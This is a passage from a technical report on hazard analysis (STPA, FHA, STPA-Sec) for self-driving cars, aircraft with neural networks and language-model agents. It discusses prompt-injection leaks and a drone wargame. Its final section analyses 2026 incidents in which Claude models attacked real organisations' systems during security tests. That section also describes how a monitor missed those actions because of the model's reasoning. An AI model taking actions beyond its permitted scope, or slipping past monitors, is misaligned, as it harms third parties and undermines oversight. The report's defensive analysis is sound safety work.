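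NHTSA found crashes in which this software did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified. The investigation has since moved to a more advanced stage, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still describes the problem as a potential failure. Any expert would list glare and fog as triggering conditions. It is harder to get the system to detect when its view is no longer good enough, a problem that SMIRK's final autoencoder also left open.

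On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo driverless taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. The insufficiency was in how the car responded, not in its perception. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, it tightened the weather limits on its cars, as The Next Web (2026) reported, which amounts to narrowing the domain.

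A system can also keep failing under a known condition after a fix. Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that the violations continued and that NHTSA is investigating again. Cars encounter stopped school buses in many scenarios, with different road layouts, angles and obstructions. A team that tests a fix only on the incidents that prompted it can easily miss failures in other scenarios.

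### Knowing when to stop looking

Nobody has a full list of unknown conditions to check against, and Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that their generator has no absolute measure of coverage. Statistics can help a little.

Borg and colleagues used *capture–recapture*, a technique for counting wildlife, to estimate how much work remained after several people had independently inspected their documents. A team could use it to estimate how many triggering conditions it has missed. Suppose one group lists 40 conditions and another lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The first group found two-thirds of the second group's conditions. If it also found two-thirds of all conditions, there are 60 in total. Together the groups have found 50, so about ten remain.

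This estimate assumes that the groups worked independently and that every condition was equally easy to find. In practice, experts often overlook the same conditions, so the true number is probably higher.

The number of missing conditions also matters less than how often cars will meet them. If a system completes *n* random trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. This bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*. To show a rate below one in a thousand, the system needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. SMIRK braked in all 25 of its trials. Even if the team had chosen those trials at random, they would only show a failure rate below about 11%.

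The estimate holds only if the trials resemble future driving, with conditions in the right proportions, and are independent of one another. Images from one drive are not independent, so a thousand of them don't count as a thousand trials. The software must also stay the same, and the tester must notice every failure.

A search for edge cases deliberately tests conditions in different proportions from those on the road. A car that fails in 20% of the generated scenarios could therefore fail far less often on the road. To estimate the failure rate on the road, the team has to multiply the frequency of each condition by the chance of failure in that condition, then add up the results. If 1% of pedestrian crossings involve a low sun and a wet road, and the car fails to detect 2% of those pedestrians, this condition accounts for one missed detection in every 5,000 crossings.

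That sum leaves out any condition nobody has found, so the team also needs a random sample of ordinary driving to estimate how often the car fails for reasons not on the team's list. The team needs a new sample when the cars start driving in a new city.

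## System-theoretic process analysis of vehicles and aircraft with learned components

STPA starts from what a vehicle does, such as braking, and works back to the reasons it might do so at the wrong moment. Those reasons can include a triggering condition such as low sun, but also a slow connection to the brakes. STPA is therefore better suited to flaws like the one in Waymo's taxis, which could detect floodwater but did not stop for it. A list of conditions that confuse cameras would not have exposed that flaw.

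*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies an extended form of STPA to a car that drives itself on motorways. The car's neural networks turn data from cameras and LiDAR (laser distance sensors) into commands for steering, accelerating and braking. The driver has to take over when the car signals.

### Losses and hazards

The analysis lists four losses: injury to anyone in the self-driving car or on the road, damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and a loss of users' trust. It is easy at this step to overlook a stakeholder and leave their loss off the list. This list includes damage only to the self-driving car, so it omits the loss to the owner of a parked van that the car hits.

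Kou and colleagues then define six hazards and trace each to the losses it could cause.

| Hazard | Injury | Damage | Violations | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car does not keep its correct position in the lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car does not keep a safe distance from other road users | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Car follows an unreasonable trajectory | | | Yes | Yes |
| Car operates outside its design domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
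| Car does not respond correctly to traffic signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car does not hand over control safely when the system degrades | Yes | Yes | | Yes |

The *STPA Handbook* warns against vague words such as "unsafe" when describing a hazard. A description is too vague if two people could watch a recording of the same drive and disagree about whether the hazard occurred. "Unreasonable trajectory" and "does not hand over control safely" both have this problem. The second would be clearer as "the car is moving and nobody is able to control it".

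Errors in the tracing carry through to later steps. Kou and colleagues link one unsafe action, misreading navigation instructions at a complicated interchange, only to the unreasonable trajectory. Under this analysis the misreading cannot injure anyone, although a car that swerves towards an exit plainly could. A team that ranked the unsafe actions by the losses they lead to would put this one near the bottom.

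The team writes a safety constraint by inverting the hazard. For example, the hazard "the car does not keep a safe distance" becomes the constraint "the car must stay far enough from any vehicle or object ahead to stop in time". The handbook also suggests a second constraint for when the car violates the first, such as "the car must detect that the gap is too short and lengthen it".

### The control structure

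In a car's control structure, the driver is at the top, the driving model is below, and the steering and brakes are at the bottom. The feedback covers the car's speed and surroundings.

The handbook uses each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must be able to detect skidding, which it can do with data from wheel-speed sensors. The driving model has to keep its stopping distance, so it needs to know the gap to the vehicle ahead, both vehicles' speeds and the road's grip. If nothing in the diagram measures grip, the team has found a flaw before analysing any commands.

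An arrow from the model to the brakes in the control structure diagram means only that the designers have provided a way to send a command, which may still arrive late or not at all. Beginners often assume that every arrow works, and a team has probably made this mistake if none of its later scenarios includes a lost command or a false reading. Vague labels such as "commands" also cause trouble in the next step, because nobody can say what it would mean for "commands" to come too early.

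### Unsafe control actions

The team next considers four ways each command could be unsafe. Kou and colleagues include a late emergency manoeuvre but do not publish a full set of unsafe cases for braking, so this table is illustrative. Every case in it leads to the hazard of an unsafe distance.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Model does not command braking when a stationary object is in the lane ahead |
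| Given | Model commands hard braking when the lane is clear and a lorry is close behind |
| Wrong timing | Model commands braking after the gap has become shorter than the stopping distance |
| Wrong duration | Model stops braking while the car is still closing on slower traffic |

People new to STPA tend to leave out the context, the part that begins with "when", "after" or "while". The omission becomes clear when they invert the row into a constraint. Without its context, the second row would be "model commands hard braking", and the constraint would forbid emergency stops.

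The late manoeuvre in *UniSTPA* has a different fault. It is described as "excessive delay in executing high-speed emergency avoidance commands", but if the model gave the command on time and the delay came afterwards, the command itself was safe. The delay would then belong in the last step of the handbook's method, as a reason why a safe command had no effect.

### Loss scenarios and requirements

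In the first of two scenarios for the braking command, a ladder has fallen from a van. The perception network was trained on very few images of debris, so it does not report the ladder. The car's process model therefore shows a clear lane, and the driving model does not command braking. Kou and colleagues list the shortage of debris images among the causes of missed obstacles, and they require a dedicated dataset and labelling standards to address it.

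In the second scenario, the neural network reports the ladder and the model commands braking in time. But other messages are congesting the car's internal network, so the command reaches the brakes too late.

A requirement needs a number that a tester can check, and some simple physics can supply one. Suppose a car travels at speed *v*, starts braking *t* seconds after its sensors could first detect the ladder, and then loses *a* metres per second of speed every second. It stops after

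*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

metres. Suppose also that the sensors can detect a ladder from 120 metres. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, on a dry road where *a* is 6, braking takes 93 metres. The other 27 metres allow a delay of 0.8 seconds, which the team can divide between the networks and the connection to the brakes. On a wet road where *a* is 4, braking alone takes 139 metres, so even an instant response would be too late. With the same delay, the car would have to drive at no more than about 100 km/h. That requirement works only if the car can tell that the road is wet, which is why the missing feedback about grip matters.

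The published requirements contain no such numbers. In one scenario, the system that monitors the design domain "lacks sensitivity" to sudden changes, and the remedy is a "high-sensitivity" monitor. As in HAZOP, a remedy that only reverses the cause is a sign that the team stopped too soon. It should have specified which changes the monitor missed and how quickly it needs to detect them.

### Where the process model is in a neural network

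STPA assumes that a controller has a process model and a separate *control algorithm*, the rules it uses to choose an action. In conventional software, an engineer can find both in the code. On Mars Polar Lander, the faulty part of the process model was a single variable that still recorded a touchdown. A neural network that maps camera images directly to steering commands has no such variable, because what it has learned about the road and how it responds are spread over the same large set of weights.

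Kou and colleagues say that they decompose the "black box", but much of that work was already done in the car they chose, which has separate modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, with explicit interfaces between them. An engineer can compare the perception module's output with the road. They exclude the hardest case, cars in which one network does everything. Even in their car, the modules are trained together, so the planning module may come to depend on details of the perception output that no engineer would recognise as an obstacle.

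Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, analysed a simulated delivery drone with a single learned controller. They replaced the control structure with the phases of the mission: take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing. Analysts test each phase separately while blocking up to half of the drone's field of view, delaying its motors or adding wind of up to 40 miles per hour, then look for conditions that tend to accompany unsafe actions. The results can support a wind limit or more training in wind. However, they are correlations and cannot explain why the drone took an action, so the method is closer to an organised search for triggering conditions than to an account of faulty control.

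### Control loops for data and training

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. They concluded that existing practice lacked control loops for developing a model from data. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds these loops and an analysis of the network's layers. *UniSTPA* likewise covers five stages: designing the driving scenes, preparing sensor data, training, verification and deployment.

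In a development loop, the controller is a team that controls a dataset or model and receives test results as feedback. Crombie (2025) identified 13 control structures in and around a language-processing tool, including some in which designers compare the tool's results with set criteria and then tune it.

This extension suits STPA because people make decisions that can be wrong, missing or late. In the motorway example, a development team might leave out scenes in which vehicles weave across each other where slip roads join, or train the model to favour fast cruising over safe merging, and both decisions are reversible.

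Other rows in the same table describe results, such as "insufficient detection of small obstacles", instead of decisions that someone makes. "The team approves the perception module although it misses debris on wet roads" would be a proper unsafe control action, and it would lead the analysts to consider what test results the team had at the time.

### Whether a network layer is a controller

DeepSTPA also treats the layers of a network as controllers, which is doubtful. According to the handbook, a controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal and usually supervises whatever is below it. Merely influencing another component is not enough. A layer performs a fixed calculation on the numbers it receives and passes on the results. It has no goal of its own, and in an ordinary image classifier it gets no feedback from the next layer while the system is running. During training, information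 about errors flows back through the layers, but the training program uses it to change them all, so the program is the better candidate for a controller.

Every control structure is a simplification, and this one may be worthwhile if it helps engineers find faults. But the four types of unsafe action fit a layer poorly, because a layer cannot decide to withhold its output or stop early. HILLS had a similar difficulty when it applied HAZOP to layers for which nobody had specified an intent.

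### Whether the extensions find more

Qi and colleagues, who developed DeepSTPA, compared it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency brake. This single case study cannot show whether other teams would find more with DeepSTPA, or whether it would help as much on other systems.

The evidence for *UniSTPA* is no stronger. Eleven of its 14 published examples of unsafe control actions occur before deployment. Kou and colleagues conclude that traditional STPA would have missed most of the 14, but they define traditional STPA as an analysis of the car in operation, which excludes the earlier stages. They also wrote the table that rates STPA "moderate" and *UniSTPA* "strong" for learned systems.

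An ordinary STPA could still find many of the same causes. An analyst who asks why the car did not brake for the ladder may well find the shortage of debris images and would record it as part of a loss scenario. The extended method records the shortage earlier and under a different heading. That may help, because the people who collect the data are more likely to look at a table about their own work. To show that the extended method finds more causes, researchers would need to have separate teams apply the two methods to the same car, then compare the results with faults that later appeared in tests.

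### Functional hazard assessment in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers already carry out an early analysis called *functional hazard assessment* (FHA). Experts list the functions of the aircraft and each of its systems, and consider what happens if a function is lost or goes wrong in each phase of flight. They classify the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. In the usual scheme, the severity of the worst effect sets the *development assurance level*, from A for a catastrophic failure to E for one with no effect on safety.

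The level determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the system, and is needed because nobody can prove software safe enough by testing alone. A catastrophic failure on a large airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

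An error in the FHA therefore affects everything after it. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues point out that a poor FHA can leave an aircraft unsafe even after rigorous testing, because engineers test it against the wrong requirements. They also doubt that the usual procedure is adequate for aircraft that fly themselves. The design of these aircraft has to cover avoiding bad weather, which used to be part of the pilot's job. Severity also depends more on the surroundings, since losing a drone over a city is worse than over farmland.

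Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, applied functional hazard assessment (FHA) to a camera system that detects other aircraft. They classified its failures twice, once for a system that advises a pilot and once for one that flies without a pilot. The work was a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops such camera systems.

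| Failure | With a pilot | Without a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stops with a warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Detection stops with a warning, another aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Detection stops without a warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection stops without a warning, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

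The columns differ in whether someone other than the network might notice the other aircraft, and the network itself could be identical in both. The milder ratings assume that pilots watch for traffic as carefully as they would without the system, which is an optimistic assumption about people supervising a machine that is usually right. The public version omits the assurance levels that the project assigned, so outsiders cannot check how the project derived requirements for the network from these ratings.

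The design also offers a practical solution to the problem of the hidden process model. The network examines one image at a time, and conventional software combines its detections into tracks of where other aircraft are going. These tracks serve as the process model, and engineers can inspect them. Cima and colleagues chose not to have a network fly the aircraft directly from camera images. The network can still miss an aircraft, but it serves as an imperfect sensor, which engineers have long experience handling.

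### Monitors around a network

Another approach is to leave the network as it is and have simpler software override it. Hobbs and colleagues (2022) used STPA on an unmanned aircraft that flies in formation and is controlled by a neural network. They derived safety constraints for a separate system that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. *UniSTPA* also proposes monitors, which can prompt the driver to take over or switch off the driving function.

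Cima and colleagues doubt that monitors can generally replace assurance of the network itself. There may be no simple safe action to fall back on, since stopping is dangerous on a motorway or a runway. Recognising the danger may be as hard as the original task. Switching between the network and its fallback can also introduce new faults, and even a perfect monitor does not make the network perform its task.

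These objections matter more for some constraints than for others. A monitor can check that an aircraft is inside a permitted area using a position and a map, neither of which has to come from the network. But to detect every aircraft that the traffic detector missed, a monitor would have to be a better traffic detector.

### Runway alignment at the highest assurance level

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by General Electric companies for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), presents a design for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A flight computer compares the three results and steers through the autopilot.

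The FHA rates loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic, so the system needs level A. Paul and colleagues trace these failures down to the networks. A network might give a wrong answer for a slightly distorted image, or a filter might reject an unfamiliar image and leave the network with nothing to process. They also count a wrong answer to a normal but new image as a failure condition, even if the network is behaving as its training led it to.

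One of the resulting requirements is that the training data include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Because nobody can list the unknown variations, another requirement is that the flight computer announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row.

The second requirement is a sensible precaution, but it is incomplete because it specifies ten cycles without defining the length of a cycle. At one image per second, the rate at which the training images were collected, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres before the warning. A real system would presumably run faster, and the requirement should specify how fast.

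The networks may also be wrong at the same time. The example network's error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. If three copies of one network make similar mistakes, their results will agree and trigger no warning. In STPA, this would be a loss scenario in which the feedback is wrong but consistent, and the team would need a source of position data that does not depend on cameras.

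### STPA on an inspection drone

In *Hazard analysis of aircraft inspection by drone assistant system using STPA*, Khail, Vidalie and Chopart (2025) analysed a drone that helps pilots inspect an aircraft before take-off. Their presentation does not identify any learned component, so it is evidence about STPA in aviation more than about machine learning. In three months they found 85 unsafe control actions and wrote 327 loss scenarios. In one of these actions, air traffic managers authorise a flight while an aircraft is taxiing through the drone's area.

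The number of scenarios is less impressive than it looks because most of them follow from the team's template. The template lists four places to look for a cause: the controller, its feedback, the path of the command, and the thing being controlled. One scenario per place for each of the 85 actions would make 340.

The two design flaws they report are better evidence. The control desk had no interlock to make it wait for the operator's approval, and the drone had no software to update its stored data after an inspection, so it could follow an old flight plan. An FHA can overlook missing functions like these because it starts from a list of functions. The team had not yet compared its results with an FHA, so we don't know whether one would have missed these two flaws. Mbaye and colleagues also consider how STPA should fit with FHA an open question.

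### Where regulators stand in 2026

Regulators have not yet settled on how to approve a neural network for the most critical functions. The FAA-sponsored study, published in July 2026, warns that existing standards may not be adequate for machine learning. One difficulty is that engineers cannot always trace parts of a network to requirements. The study proposes structured safety arguments instead, but these are not FAA policy.

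In Europe, the second issue of EASA's concept paper gives developers objectives they can already use, which it describes as a basis for later rules rather than definitive guidance. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. It therefore covers the traffic detector that advises a pilot but not the version that flies without one.

Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI. They report that Europe and the United States restrict AI in aviation to systems that are not safety-critical, and do not allow models to learn during flight. One expert questioned whether it makes sense to certify in advance a system whose behaviour is meant to change. Freezing the model avoids that problem, but a manufacturer that discovers a weakness from flight data then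 has to certify a corrected version before the aircraft can use it.

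## Analysing language-model deployments and agents, including attacks on them

An agent built on a language model often has a much less specific task than a neural network that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line, which reads only the instruments its designers chose. The agent's model plans the work and calls *tools*, programs that read a calendar, search the web or send an email, and each result becomes part of the text that the model processes next. Tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private files and send messages can leak the files. Hazard analysis of agents therefore concentrates on sequences of actions and the information that passes between them.

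### A calendar agent with three tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has tools for listing events, changing events and sending emails. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and includes details of the medical appointment, even though nobody has attacked the system and every tool has worked.

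Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA. The stakeholders are the user and, indirectly, the other people at the meeting. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely news, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. Doshi and colleagues derive a requirement from each loss. The first is that notification emails contain only the essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user explicitly authorises it. The second is that the agent promptly notifies the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

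The paper does not draw a control structure or go through the four types of unsafe control action. It warns that the agent might move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, but neither of its two example requirements prevents that. An analyst who asked when it is unsafe to change an event would probably have added a third requirement to cover this.

### Turning requirements into rules

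A language model may interpret the same requirement differently each time, so Doshi and colleagues translate the privacy and notification requirements into rules that ordinary software can check. The privacy requirement becomes a data-flow rule, which limits who may receive which information. An event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain information that is private to its recipient. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so an email to him can't include its title. The notification requirement becomes an ordering rule, which says that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

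Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules in four tiers.

| Tier | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | An email contains details private to its recipient |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Each attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The agent sends the first notification after a change |
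| Confirmation | Asks the user | The agent wants to include private information |

To apply these rules, the software needs a way to identify private data. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to supply labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether anyone has verified its output. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, in which such annotations are currently optional.

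The agent moved the meeting because of the medical appointment, so the new time is "derived" from private information. Read literally, the data-flow rule therefore blocks the email that the ordering rule requires. The paper also suggests that a cautious developer could forbid all emails once the agent has listed the user's events, but the agent has to list them to find a clash. A team would have to decide that a new meeting time is safe to reveal, or have the agent ask the user every time.

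### What the check in Alloy established

Doshi and colleagues then described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps, up to a set limit, for violations of a stated condition, such as "no private data reaches an unauthorised tool". Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the attendees.

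Up to its step limit, this check is stronger than running the agent a thousand times, because it includes sequences that a language model would rarely choose. But the analyser examined a description of the system, not working software, and the researchers had not yet built the program that intercepts tool calls. The result also depends on the labels being correct. If the calendar labels the medical appointment "public", the rules will let its title through. The search would also miss a leak that takes more steps than the limit, and an agent that passed could still delete a critical event, because no rule forbids it.

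### Whether this works for general-purpose agents

Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with a narrow task. They doubt that developers can secure general-purpose agents this way, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for agents with such a wide scope. HAZOP has the same difficulty with a general assistant, because it looks for deviations from a system's design intent, and a general assistant has no definite design intent.

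Some data-flow rules would still carry over. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and publish their contents. A ban on sending private data to any tool that publishes would block this, whatever task the user had set. Labels also keep the number of rules manageable. Three tools form six ordered pairs in which one tool's output could reach the other, but fifty tools form 2,450, too many to assess by hand. One rule about private data and public destinations covers many of these pairs.

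Ordering rules are hard to apply to a general agent because they depend on the task. An agent must send an email after changing a meeting, but not after searching for a recipe. What counts as a leak can also depend on the task, since a user may want the agent to send their medical records to a new doctor. A general agent would therefore have to ask for confirmation much more often, and people stop paying attention when they get too many requests. It may be more practical for a general assistant to pass each job to a narrow agent that has only a few tools and its own rules. The assistant could still choose the wrong agent, but that agent could do only limited damage.

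### Systems that answer questions from documents

Hazard analysis of language models began before agents were common. In 2022 Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues at OpenAI published a framework for analysing the technical, social, political and economic hazards of Codex, an early model that wrote code. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University then adopted STPA. Schulker's *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024) presents the method for software that contains language models. *Ensuring Safety in AI/LLM Systems for Open-Source Intelligence*, by Davison, Walsh and Lau, applies it to intelligence work that uses publicly available information.

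Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, used STPA to help the US Department of Defense test systems that retrieve documents and have a language model answer questions from them. They had found that even experts struggled to list hazards from scratch, and that long lists overwhelmed the people setting priorities. So they reduced the hazards they found in the literature to six scenarios that a team can adapt. The ratings below are for a fictional analyst who uses such a system to study business competitors.

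| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices a poor answer | High | High |
| Malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
| User relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
| User cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High |
| User puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate |
| System gives unacceptable content in reply to an innocent question | Low | Low |

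The most useful part is the list of tests for each scenario. To find out whether people notice poor answers, a team can measure whether the system retrieves the right documents and answers faithfully from them, but it also has to watch people use the system. The list includes only tests involving users for two scenarios: a user who cannot correct an answer, and a user who relies on the system too much or too little. A team therefore could not assess either scenario from the model's benchmark scores alone.

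The scenarios are less precise than those an STPA should produce. Over-reliance and under-reliance are opposite problems, and a warning that reduces one may worsen the other. The underlying diagram is also a chain, in which a user asks a question, the system answers, the user acts on the answer and harm may follow. It leaves out whoever selects and updates the documents, so an analyst could easily overlook outdated documents as the cause of a poor answer.

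### Attacks as causes of unsafe control actions

*STPA-Sec*, a version of STPA for security, adds attacks to the causes that analysts consider in the last step. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) argues that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in whether someone intends the harm.

For the calendar agent, one unsafe control action is "Agent emails details of the medical appointment to someone who is not attending it." The language model might do this by mistake, or because an attacker has hidden an instruction in a meeting invitation. The data-flow rule blocks both because it checks the email's contents, regardless of why the agent wrote it. A filter that detects suspicious instructions would stop only the attack, and only if it recognised the wording.

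Security teams more often start from a list of threats. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. It stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have). A team considers each threat for each part of the system, much as a HAZOP team applies guidewords. Considering information disclosure for outgoing email would probably reveal the calendar agent's leak. STRIDE is weaker when an agent does something harmful that it has permission to do, such as moving an important meeting. It also doesn't identify which losses matter most.

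STPA-Sec covers both of these, but a team using it still has to know what attackers can do. An analyst who has never heard of hidden instructions won't write them down as a cause, so a list of known attacks is useful in the last step.

### A wargame on paper

Walsh and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute tested STPA-Sec in a wargame. The system was a group of surveillance drones guarding a military base, with an AI agent that let one person supervise them all. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team used a modified version to plan attacks without knowing the design. The red team worked out five tasks that any such system must perform, such as avoiding obstacles and reporting observations, and the blue team's design included all five.

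Both teams listed the same four losses, but the blue team ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the red team ranked loss of sensitive information first. The blue team also missed a hazard that the red team identified, a drone that nobody can control.

The red team proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had anticipated ten. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. One failed attack relied on disguise, which the blue team had countered with tags that identify friendly forces. One successful attack used decoys to draw the drones away from the real threat, which was possible because the drones automatically investigated anything ambiguous.

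The decoy attack is a good reason to analyse the whole system, because it would work even if the vision model made no mistakes. A stray animal could also draw a drone away by accident. A single requirement, that no drone may leave its route unless another covers the gap, would address both.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks, but their blue team missed more than half of them. The exercise can't show whether STPA-Sec helped, because it had no second blue team using STRIDE or working without a method. The teams also judged the attacks by discussion. For at least one attack, which used a visual pattern to confuse the vision model, they concluded that only a practical test could show whether the defences would work.

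### Where safety and security conflict

Some requirements that prevent accidents make attacks easier. A drone that loses a sensor should probably land before it hits someone, but an attacker who can disturb the sensor can then ground the drone and leave part of the base unwatched. The red team's list included an attack of this kind. Similarly, a drone that reports every doubtful movement is less likely to miss an intruder, but attackers can exploit this to flood the operator with alerts.

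Blocking too many messages can also cause problems. If the calendar agent's software blocks every email that might contain private information, Bob may not find out that a meeting has moved. That is a nuisance, but in a hospital the blocked message could be a warning about a patient.

STPA-Sec puts both requirements in the same analysis and traces each to a loss, but it doesn't settle these conflicts. In the wargame, the blue team ranked loss of life above loss of the mission, so the drone should land. The team then needs another requirement to protect the mission, such as sending a second drone to cover the gap. If separate safety and security teams wrote the requirements, they might not discover the conflict until someone attacked.

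### The 2026 test incidents

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In September it added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as having no internet access, but it was connected because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

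Neither company's account uses STAMP, so the analysis in this table and the paragraphs after it is this report's own. It lists what each controller's process model contained. The AI models' process models are inferred from their actions and written reasoning.

| Controller | Process model | Reality | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | The environment is sealed | It could reach the internet | A check of the network before each run |
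| Irregular's engineers | The target's name is fictional | A real website used it | A repeat of the name check before each run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company is part of the exercise | The company had no connection with it | A list of permitted targets |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public software registry is simulated | It was real | A reliable way to find out, or someone to ask |
| Internal research model | The internet is a replica | It was real | Notice that the target had shut down after 24 hours |
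| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belong to the exercise | They belonged to someone else | A working way to report that the task was impossible |

The testers' mistake mattered most because they told the models it was a fact. A STAMP analysis would therefore begin with an unsafe control action by people: "Testers start a run while the environment can reach outside systems." The models' attacks come later, as does the human failure to stop any run after the model had left the exercise.

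Feedback existed but arrived far too late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the fact. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns that such delays can make otherwise valid controls ineffective. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Signs of an attack are also normal in the records of tests where the task is to carry one out.

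A wrong process model only partly explains what the models did. Anthropic replayed a point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing malicious software, and added evidence that the internet was real. The evidence raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without it. Only an unambiguous statement that the connection was live stopped it from using its original route. In STPA's terms, the control algorithm was also at fault, because the model's choice of action hardly changed when its stated view of the situation did.

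Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on permission. Its reasoning already described the company as real, and in replays it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Irregular says that the instructions for its test included the target's internal addresses. But giving a model those addresses does not forbid it to look elsewhere, and Anthropic says that none of the prompts set such a limit.

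Better instructions would therefore have helped, but their effect fades. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the task's scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. These tests ran for hours, and a program that blocks connections to any address not on a permitted list would work equally well throughout. This is Doshi and colleagues' reason for enforcing rules outside the agent.

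The models also needed a way to end a task they could not complete. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It then broke into someone else's machine, and it tried to end the task seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a clear option to end an impossible task, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

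Safeguards can inherit the same wrong process model. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads records after a run, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When that reasoning was hidden, the monitor flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning doesn't work in general, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal model's attack if that model had not written about the harm.

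Anthropic's new rules for testers address most of these gaps. Before every evaluation, testers must check that the environment is sealed. They must also confirm that the task is possible and run a monitor that can end the exercise. The prompt must say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This wording is better because it still applies if a misconfiguration leaves the model with internet access.

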